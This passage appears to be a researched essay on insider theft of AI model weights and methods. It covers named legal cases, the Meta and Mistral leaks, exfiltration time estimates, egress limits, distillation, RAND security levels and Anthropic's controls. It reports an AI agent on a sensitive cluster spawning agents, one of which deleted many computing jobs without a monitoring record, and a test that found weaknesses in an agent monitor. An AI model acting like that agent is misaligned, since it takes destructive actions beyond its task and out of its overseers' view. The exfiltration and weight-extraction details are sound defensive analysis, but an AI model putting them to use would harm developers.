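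If prosecutors are right about the dates, the recording began well before 28 September. OpenAI found the device about two days after somebody put it behind the television, but that could be up to four weeks after the first recording. Even four weeks would be faster than detection in most of the government cases. Monitoring of OpenAI's computers might have shown his questions about meeting rooms, but not the recording if the device used the television only for power.

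### Did Alfozan have help from Saudi Arabia?

Prosecutors have described extensive contacts between Alfozan and Saudi officials, but they have not charged him with espionage or with acting as a foreign agent. According to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), they told the court in October that he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in the kingdom. In May 2026 the family member told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan allegedly replied "100", slang for complete agreement. Prosecutors also cited messages between him and the Saudi communications ministry.

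Alfozan had planned to fly one-way to Riyadh with his wife and infant son on 12 October. After his arrest, his wife and son left without him. Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought their business-class tickets, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay Alfozan's whole bail. At a hearing on 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse asked whether the offer would stand at $10 million and compared it to a blank cheque. He ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk.

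These contacts suggest that people in the Saudi government wanted Alfozan to work there and were willing to help him leave. The contacts do not show that anyone asked him to record meetings. An engineer hoping for a senior job in Riyadh might have made the recordings on his own to become more valuable. In October, prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. The recruitment of two Twitter employees a decade earlier makes it reasonable to investigate a Saudi connection, but it is not evidence against Alfozan.

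The bail offer is also weak evidence of spying. *The Oregonian* reported that a Saudi consulate helped pay bail for a student accused of killing a teenager with his car in Portland in 2016, and that the student fled before his trial. That case gave Tse good reason to worry about flight, but it also suggests that Saudi officials will help a citizen who has done no work for them.

In November, defence lawyer David Rizk asked for Alfozan's release. Rizk wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating and pointed to the recordings. On 24 November Tse ruled for the defence, saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." He set a bond of $1 million. Alfozan had to pay half, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according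 to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

The next day prosecutors asked the court to put Alfozan back in custody, arguing that he had as much reason to flee as before. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December, KQED reported. Alfozan's lawyer said he had complied with all the conditions of his release.

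No court has found that Alfozan acted for a government, but senior officials have treated the case as a national security matter from the start. When the Justice Department announced the arrest, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, tied it to a "global super intelligence race" and to protecting American technology from foreign threats. Prosecutors may add national security charges later. For now, they have to prove only that he used the recorder or tried to, and don't have to prove why.

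The parties are also arguing about evidence. Chhabria has said he is worried that the defence is not receiving everything it should. According to Constantin, prosecutors object to the defence's plan to review the evidence with Claude, an AI model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

### xAI and Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped train its chatbot, Grok. On 28 August 2025 xAI sued him for stealing trade secrets. The following account comes from xAI's complaint, as summarised in Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

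xAI let Li sell about $7 million of the shares he had received as part of his pay, in two batches on 23 and 25 July. On the day of the second sale, he allegedly copied large amounts of confidential material to his own devices. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI that was due to start on 19 August.

xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August during a routine review of its security logs, 17 days after it happened. If so, its monitoring worked better than Google's did with Ding, whose main uploads sat in the logs for months. But Li had already left, so the review gave xAI grounds to pursue him without preventing the copying.

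According to xAI, Li admitted the theft in meetings on 14 and 15 August and in a handwritten note, with his criminal lawyer present. He also allegedly admitted trying to conceal it. The note would be strong evidence if xAI describes it accurately, but xAI is suing him. Li did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

xAI then had trouble getting its material back. Li handed over devices and gave the company permission to search them and his accounts. But xAI alleges that he had changed the password to an important account on 11 August, which made the permission useless there, and that it later found other accounts he had not disclosed.

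In a separate lawsuit, xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its secrets through former employees, including a second engineer who had allegedly copied source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case on 15 June 2026. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Lin did not let xAI amend its complaint again because the rewritten version still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

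Lin's ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not settle whether Li copied the files. No known ruling in xAI's suit against Li has settled that either. A company's own logs can show that an employee copied something, but they seldom show what a new employer knew or what it did with the material.

### The weights that Meta and Mistral had shared

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models. It published the code to run them, but gave the weights only to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights through the file-sharing system BitTorrent.

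Meta asked websites to take down copies but could not delete those on private computers. It acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process and said it would keep sharing its models with researchers. It did not publicly name the leaker, who was presumably someone it had approved or someone an approved user had trusted.

Approving people one by one gives little protection when the list is long. Suppose each recipient has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking the files, independently of the others. With 1,000 recipients, the chance that at least one leaks them is about 63 per cent. One leak is enough, because the files can be copied repeatedly without losing quality.

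A Mistral model leaked in a similar way. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. It was an older model that Mistral had built on Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, and the leaked copy was compressed to run on cheaper hardware.

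The copy also carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help a company recognise its own model or trace who received it. A watermark cannot undo a leak. Mensch suggested that the user credit Mistral, and did not demand that they take the files down.

Neither leaker was strictly an insider, though both leaks probably began with someone misusing access that a developer had granted. The leaks seem to have done limited commercial damage, since Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download in July 2023 and Mistral had already moved on to newer models. A leak of a developer's best unreleased model would matter much more.

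### Why so few cases are public

Since the Mistral leak, no AI developer has publicly confirmed that an insider stole a leading model's weights. There may have been no such theft. Employees who want to help a competitor or start a company may also prefer to take designs, code and plans, which they can use to build the next model. A rival would find it hard to admit that it was selling a copy of another company's model. That preference would fit the accusations against Li and Alfozan, and what Ding took.

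The two known leaks of weights came to light because the leakers put the files on public websites. If a foreign government received stolen weights and kept quiet, the developer might never notice. The CIA might likewise not have noticed the theft of its hacking tools if they had not been published.

Developers may also keep quiet about a theft they discover, because customers and investors might lose confidence and because a company can often deal with a suspect by dismissing them. The public knows about Li because xAI sued him, and about Ding and Alfozan because prosecutors charged them. The complaint against Alfozan did not name the company, but OpenAI confirmed that it was the employer and had called the FBI.

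OpenAI was less open about an earlier breach, in 2023, when a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The company told its staff and board, but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual and no customer information had been stolen. *The New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024. The hacker was an outsider, but the company could also have decided not to disclose a theft by an employee.

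The law does little to fill the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state. Its definition covers the theft of model weights only when the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a spy stole a developer's best model without causing such harm, the developer would not have to report the theft under that part of the definition.

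## How does stealing model weights differ from stealing documents?

Reality Winner took a single printed report, and the case against Ahmad Abouammo concerned the private details of two Twitter accounts. A model's weights are very large, and a thief needs most of them. Their size therefore gives AI developers a defence that the NSA and Twitter lacked, though it protects only the weights.

| | Documents | Hacking tools | User records | Model weights |
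|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Small | Small to large | A few lines each | A terabyte or more for a leading model |
| Is a part useful? | Yes, even one page | Yes, even one exploit | Yes, even one phone number | A small part probably is not |
| Who needs to read them? | Often thousands of people | The people who write and use them | Some support and technical staff | Few people, though many use the model |
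| Can a person memorise them? | The main points | The idea, but rarely the code | Yes | No |
| Can the owner undo the theft? | No, but it can change its plans | No, but software makers can fix the flaw | No, and the user stays exposed | No, and the copy keeps working |

Millions of people can use a chatbot without receiving the model's weights, so few people need access to them. A document is useful only to someone who can read it, and anyone who can read it can copy it, if only by hand. In 2024 RAND suggested that a developer guarding against insiders should let no more than 20 people copy the weights, and no more than 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. By contrast, Linwei Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 people could open many of the Google documents he copied.

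A small part of a model is probably worthless. A model produces each word by passing numbers through a long series of layers, and a large gap in any of them is likely to spoil the result. RAND doubted that 1 per cent of the weights would be useful but thought a quarter might give a thief dangerous capabilities. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some parts of the network for each word, so a copy with parts missing might still run.

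Nobody can memorise weights as Ana Montes memorised reports. Reading out a trillion numbers at one a second would take about 31,700 years.

No owner can recall a stolen digital copy, but some can limit the damage. Microsoft fixed the flaws that the NSA's stolen hacking tools exploited, which protected every computer that installed the update. Using stolen model weights doesn't depend on a flaw that someone could fix, and the developer cannot switch the copy off. The weights do lose value as better models appear, whereas the danger to a dissident doesn't fade in the same way once a leaked document has identified him to a government.

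### How long does a terabyte take to leave?

Suppose a model has one trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The model then takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Transferring it would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

A thief may not need to take all of a model's weights at full precision. RAND noted that models still perform decently when each weight is stored in half a byte, and a quarter of such a copy might still be dangerous.

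| What leaves | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model, 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| A half-byte copy, 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 46 days |
| A quarter of that copy, 125 gigabytes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

RAND therefore advised developers to assume, when setting limits, that the useful size of a model is at most a tenth of the actual file size.

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network, or how fast, and it works however the thief got in. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre's network, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes that way. Such a cap would be fairly simple to enforce, according to Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. It would do little to protect source code or dissidents' emails, which are small enough to fit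 under almost any practical limit.

The limit gives defenders more time to detect a theft but does not identify the thief. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* explains that catching someone is too late once the whole model is out. In the twelve insider cases with known dates, the median time to detection was about a year, so a 93-day delay helps only if somebody is watching the traffic.

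A public chatbot also has to send out a great deal of text. One data centre sends out 1 to 10 terabytes a day, about the size of a leading model, according to an estimate posted in the discussion of *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*. Sending 1 terabyte a day takes an average of 93 megabits a second. A limit high enough to serve the chatbot's customers would let a thief take the trillion-parameter model in a day, but the theft would displace every customer and somebody would notice. A thief who used 1 per cent of the capacity would need about 100 days and would be much harder to spot.

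Compression can narrow this gap, because text shrinks more than weights do. A developer that compressed outgoing text to a tenth of its size could set the limit ten times lower, and the theft would take ten times as long. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable models could be limited to sending out very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would write the full text for the user.

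Limits on researchers can be much tighter, though how much they slow a thief depends on their design. In one of RAND's examples, a server releases 400 kilobytes an hour, so copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. In another, each of 50 accounts has a monthly allowance of 1 gigabyte. A thief who controlled all 50 could take the whole model in 20 months, or a tenth of it in two months.

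These limits do not cover portable drives. A pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte, and one that writes 500 megabytes a second could copy the whole model in about 33 minutes. Peter Williams used a portable drive to take code from Trenchant's offline network. The size of the CIA's folder of finished tools may have helped protect it, but size did not stop Harold Martin. An administrator who controls the limits could also raise them.

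### Why can't a developer lock the weights away?

To sell a model's answers online, a developer loads copies of its weights onto many servers, often in several data centres, so it cannot keep them only on a computer in a sealed room. RAND listed five settings in which a model may need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, service to the public, and installation at another organisation. A thief needs only the worst-guarded copy, and RAND warned that researchers may leave copies on internal servers that nobody is tracking.

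Researchers also need more than the model's answers. They retrain models, look for faults and study what the weights do, and some popular software for this work gives them the full weights. Tools that give narrower access can also expose the weights. If a function returns one weight at a time, an engineer can run it a trillion times to collect them all. An engineer can also extract the weights with a tool that scores the model using any formula the user chooses.

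### Why do methods leak more easily?

The methods for building a model, such as designs, training recipes and ways of selecting data, take up far less space than the model itself. In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that such knowledge has no natural "size defense", because some of the most valuable ideas are short. Their example is the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer design behind today's language models. An engineer could have leaked it in a phone call or at a party.

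Methods are also spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and many employees need them to do their jobs. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that developers had to guard methods years before weights because they were already working out how to build much more powerful models. He thought a spy could learn these methods just by attending San Francisco parties or looking through office windows. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that employees who change jobs also take knowledge with them.

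The value of that knowledge is uncertain. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* estimates that an insider's extra information is like seeing public news and rumours about AI 2.5 months early. Staff consulted for the paper gave similar answers. But this is an informal estimate of how much the information helps someone follow the field and work on safety. A competitor with a complete training recipe might gain much more.

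### Does guarding the weights protect a developer's lead?

Stolen weights give a thief a working model, while stolen methods help the thief build new ones and can improve each later generation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some methods more valuable than any single model. They cite research showing that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

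Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a model's weights reveal its design but little else about how the developer made it. One exception would be a model trained on its developer's internal documents, because a thief might extract their contents by questioning the model.

Whether stealing weights or documents does more harm depends on the thief. A training recipe is of limited use to a group without the chips, data and engineers to follow it, though the group could sell it to someone who has them. A group that steals weights needs only enough computing power to run the model. Guarding the weights alone would therefore keep a developer's current model from many people who could never build their own, but would not protect the developer's lead over a well-equipped rival.

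### Can rivals copy a model by questioning it?

Some people argue that weight theft matters less than it seems because a rival can learn from a model without taking it. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a strong model's answers to many questions. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024. They turned these into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This example comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026).

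Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to train competing models. According to LawAI, Elon Musk testified that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to at least some extent and that AI companies generally do this to one another.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, using intermediaries to evade restrictions on who may use the models. They called distillation the core of the companies' development work and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

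SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* collects the counts Anthropic has published for four of the companies. Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are Anthropic's allegations against its competitors, and nobody has independently verified them.

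An egress limit would not stop distillation, because the model's answers leave the network as part of normal service. If each answer were 5 kilobytes, 28.8 million of them would total about 144 gigabytes, roughly a seventh the size of the trillion-parameter model.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. American and Chinese officials had already discussed the matter in Chengdu in July. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

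The timing somewhat supports the second view. According to SCSP, the American lead on an index of more than 50 tests shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025. Most of that narrowing came before the campaigns the agencies describe. The lead then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, although the agencies say several of the companies were distilling American models that year. However, earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and the lead might have grown more without distillation.

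The case against DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original R1, so GPT-5 could have contributed only to later versions.

### What would a thief gain over a distiller?

The other argument for worrying less about theft is that anyone can download open models that are only months behind. British government testers estimated in mid-2026 that the best open models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Banerjee doubts that stolen weights would fetch much money if the gap is that small. A thief would also struggle to sell access to the model, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs.

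But distillation copies only selected skills and cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, as AsiaOne reported. A distiller also needs continued access to the model, and the developer can close the distiller's accounts or, as the American agencies recommended, subtly alter the answers it receives. Someone with the weights has the full model at once and doesn't need the developer's servers to use it.

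The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. The developer cannot monitor how the stolen model is used or suspend users who ask it for help with a weapon, and further training can remove the model's tendency to refuse. Open models can be used and retrained in the same way, so the stolen model's only advantage for misuse is any greater ability it has. That advantage could still matter. For instance, a few months' lead in finding software flaws may be enough to attack systems before their owners can repair them.

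The difference is largest for a model its developer has not released. Outsiders cannot distill it because they cannot query it, and it may be well ahead of any open model. Banerjee considers such a model most worth stealing if it speeds up AI research, since a country that is behind could use it to catch up.

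## Which protections at AI developers would have stopped these people?

In 2024, RAND published the best-known plan for protecting model weights. Anthropic's safety policy refers to the plan's security levels, and a task force has since begun turning the highest level into a detailed standard.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights and sorted them into nine groups. Most concern software, hardware or buildings, but one concerns people and includes bribing or extorting an employee and getting a spy hired. Insiders can also help with many of the other methods. For example, RAND noted that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

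Experts then estimated how likely each route was to work for each of five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. They agreed much more about ordinary hacking than about bribery or break-ins, but most thought insiders were a significant danger. RAND used the estimates to define five security levels, each including the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some controls that affect insiders |
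|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access lists for sensitive material and a record of who used it |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Logs of all sensitive actions, and tracking of every copy of the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people, software that makes copying hard, and an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and occasional integrity tests of employees |
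| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, and supervision of everybody who has access |

SL2 is not meant to stop insiders, and RAND called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND grouped insiders with criminal syndicates at SL3 because defending against either takes a similar investment. The controls also overlap, since whatever restricts an employee also restricts a hacker who has stolen that employee's password.

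RAND ranks attackers by their resources, so Linwei Ding, who copied Google's documents for his own benefit, would fit at SL3. An employee who spies for an intelligence service is harder to place on this scale. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba for 16 years, belongs with the state operations at SL4 or SL5.

Limiting who can access model weights and limiting how fast data can leave were two of the most useful controls against insiders, but also among the most disputed. Some experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless only a few dozen people had access, while others called that restriction unnecessary or unworkable. Supporters of limits on data transfer thought they would be very effective and have almost no side effects, while opponents thought they would fail to stop theft and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

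### Who is working on the highest level?

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers and data centre operators. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the project's two leaders, said it aimed to make SL5 an option for American developers within three years.

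Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026. The web edition contains 43 controls and is meant to protect against the strongest states by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staffing because developers have to plan those years ahead. A company that builds an ordinary data centre now may be unable to convert it later.

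In May 2026, Anthropic said in its safety roadmap that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might exist. By October it had built prototypes and run real workloads in them to measure the slowdown. The prototypes did not have physical security to match, but Anthropic planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

### Which insiders do the developers leave out?

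Anthropic calls the protections for its more dangerous models ASL-3, a label of its own that is not the same as RAND's SL3. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said these protections aim to stop most attackers from stealing weights, but it excluded three groups:

- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance by compromising an insider
- about ten non-state groups that have resources like a state's and can develop new attacks
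- "sophisticated insiders", and insiders with persistent access to systems that process weights

The last exclusion is broader than it sounds because Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access, not skill. The term covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That leaves mainly insiders who would first have to get around the access rules. Edward Snowden, Joshua Schulte and Ali Alzabarah all ran or maintained computer systems, so people in similar jobs at Anthropic would probably fall outside its stated protection.

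This exclusion used to be narrower. Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (Anthropic, 2026). The August 2026 risk report still left out sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic said that no leading developer, itself included, could yet defend against them and the strongest state hackers, according to a security blog's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so that rating is too high for Anthropic's protection against them.

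Employees of other companies are also a concern. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, which would include any at its cloud partners, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In April 2026 contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. They did not get the weights, and Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

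Although it excludes some insiders from its promise, Anthropic does have controls that apply to them. Its February report lists ten security measures, several of which restrict employees directly:

- Egress limits apply to the sensitive parts of its network.
- A second employee must approve a request for access to weights.
- Only approved company devices can sign in to systems that contain weights, and only approved software can run on employees' computers.
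- People with special rights on cloud systems must sign in again every hour.
- Software searches a central set of logs for suspicious patterns.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic unless somebody has allowed it. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff and other AI systems.

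Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends much stronger protections for models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. A developer should be able to make a strong case that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access could not use its models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The controls would have to bind everyone, including the chief executive, and security against theft would be roughly at SL4. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. Its old policy was firmer. It required particular security measures at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

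*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares twelve companies' policies, including version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. It lists keeping "unauthorized actors" away from model weights as a common element. An engineer who steals weights may have had permission to use them, so this aim does not establish which insiders a company expects to stop. The shared aim is therefore not enough to rank OpenAI and Google DeepMind against Anthropic.

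A policy for protecting model weights may also do little to protect other secrets. OpenAI's staff found a hidden recorder in a conference room in September 2026. RAND's SL3 includes routine sweeps for unauthorised devices, and Anthropic said in 2024 that it planned regular sweeps for surveillance equipment.

### What have outsiders verified?

Outsiders have checked other parts of Anthropic's safety work more closely than its defences against employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a different chapter of the February report and concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case there. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Neither exercise tested whether a human employee could take model weights out of the company.

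About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's procedures, but the review does not cover whether the protections work. Readers of the August report cannot judge this either, because Anthropic removed caveats about six of the ten security measures without identifying which six. Anthropic has good reason to hide weaknesses from thieves, but this means the public largely has to trust that the listed measures work.

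An accident at Anthropic exposed a gap in its monitoring. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an open-ended task to an AI agent on a cluster with very sensitive resources. That agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It found out because the jobs were gone, and it would not have noticed a theft by copying that way.

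### Six people and five protections

The table below applies five protections to six people at the organisations where they worked. The entries are judgements, and they assume that each protection worked as intended and that each person behaved as they did in reality.

The egress limit here also covers portable drives. The two-person rule covers bulk copying, administrators' access to stored data and lookups of private user records, but not ordinary reading. "Would slow" means the person would probably have taken less or been caught sooner. The entries for Alzabarah are based on allegations.

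| Person | Egress limit | Two-person rule | Compartments | Log review by a separate team | Reports by colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden | Would slow: he copied in bulk for months | Would slow: he needed approval for drives, but had colleagues' credentials | Would slow: he could have read less as an analyst | Would slow: searches of colleagues' drives were hard to justify | Would slow: a colleague noticed his unusually full drive |
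| Schulte | Would slow: he copied the archives in one evening | Would block: he opened the backups alone | Would slow: each backup would have held fewer tools | Would slow: reviewers could have acted only after the copying | Would not affect: managers already knew about his dispute |
| Montes | Would not affect: she memorised documents | Would not affect: she only read | Would not affect: her job required the material | Would not affect: she looked up only what her job covered | Would slow: a colleague's report helped identify her four years later |
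| Alzabarah | Would not affect: user records are tiny | Would slow: he needed a pretext for each lookup | Would block: his job did not require private user details | Would slow: 5,502 lookups in one day stood out | Would not affect: no colleague is known to have seen the lookups |
| Ding | Would not affect: he uploaded small files over 11 months | Would not affect: he pasted documents one at a time | Would slow: too many people could open the documents | Would slow: he uploaded nearly 600 files in three months | Would not affect: his intern's badge scans came after the main uploads |
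| Hanssen | Would not affect: he carried out paper | Would not affect: he read files as an ordinary user | Would slow: he searched cases outside his duties | Would slow: he searched for his own hiding places | Would slow: a relative in the FBI raised concerns in 1990 |

Only two of the 30 entries are rated "would block". Even those protections could have failed because of a shared password in Schulte's case or an old permission in Alzabarah's.

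Log review and compartments would each have affected five of the six, more than any other protection. The value of log review depends on how soon a team reads the logs. Reading Robert Hanssen's searches within a week could have ended his spying years earlier, but a team that read Schulte's logs a week late might have found the files already gone.

The table probably overstates how well each of the five protections would have worked, because insiders adapt, as Montes did in her computer searches. Hanssen might have stopped searching for his own name if he had known that somebody read the search records.

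The egress limit does poorly here because most of the six took things that were small or on paper. It would have slowed all six if they had tried to take a terabyte of weights. The table is a better guide for training methods, which are much smaller than weights.

### What would tighter security cost?

Anthropic has given some idea of how much other work security improvements can displace. From April 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and stopped developing most new product features. Most teams had met their security targets by early summer. The effort covered much more than insider threats, so it gives only a rough upper limit on how much work controls against insiders would displace.

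Security work can also delay a model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company would use the time to develop new protections, chiefly against hacking by the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company might wait longer if he was not satisfied by January. The delay shows that a leading developer will accept lost time for safety, but not that it would accept the permanent inconvenience of SL5's isolated network, to which engineers could not connect an outside device even to fix an urgent fault.

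Monitoring can also damage trust between a company and its staff. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees and its software wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them each working day. That makes three false alarms a day, or about 750 a year, and each may lead a security officer to read an innocent person's messages. Researchers who expect this may stop asking colleagues for help or exploring files outside their own project.

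Some of these controls could also lead employers to suspect people because of their nationality again. For example, software that looks for foreign logins will flag employees with family abroad more often if they visit them. Location can still be useful evidence, as it was with Alzabarah and Ding. But in both cases it was suspicious because it didn't match what the employer believed, and reviewers can look for such mismatches without singling out any country.

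Secrecy rules may also silence staff with safety concerns. When a project is split into compartments, fewer people know enough to notice a problem, and someone who sees only part of the project may be unsure whether a worry is justified. Central records could also reveal who made an anonymous complaint.

Anthropic's policy includes some safeguards against this. The company gives its full risk reports to at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously to a choice of recipients. It promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But this second promise does not free an employee to publish confidential evidence. Sharing the full reports so widely also makes a leak more likely, a risk Anthropic accepts so that staff can challenge what it tells the public.

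Those who want tighter security think weaker security would be worse. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach the highest security level and argues that AI will increasingly help weaker attackers as well as states. Anthropic expects stealing its models' weights to become more attractive as it closes easier ways to misuse or copy the models.

To address the worry about slower research, RAND proposes changing the tools that researchers use. If software lets them run experiments on a model without being able to copy it, a company can give only a few people full access and still let many others work. Anthropic announced plans for these tools in 2024. Such tools would do less to protect training methods.
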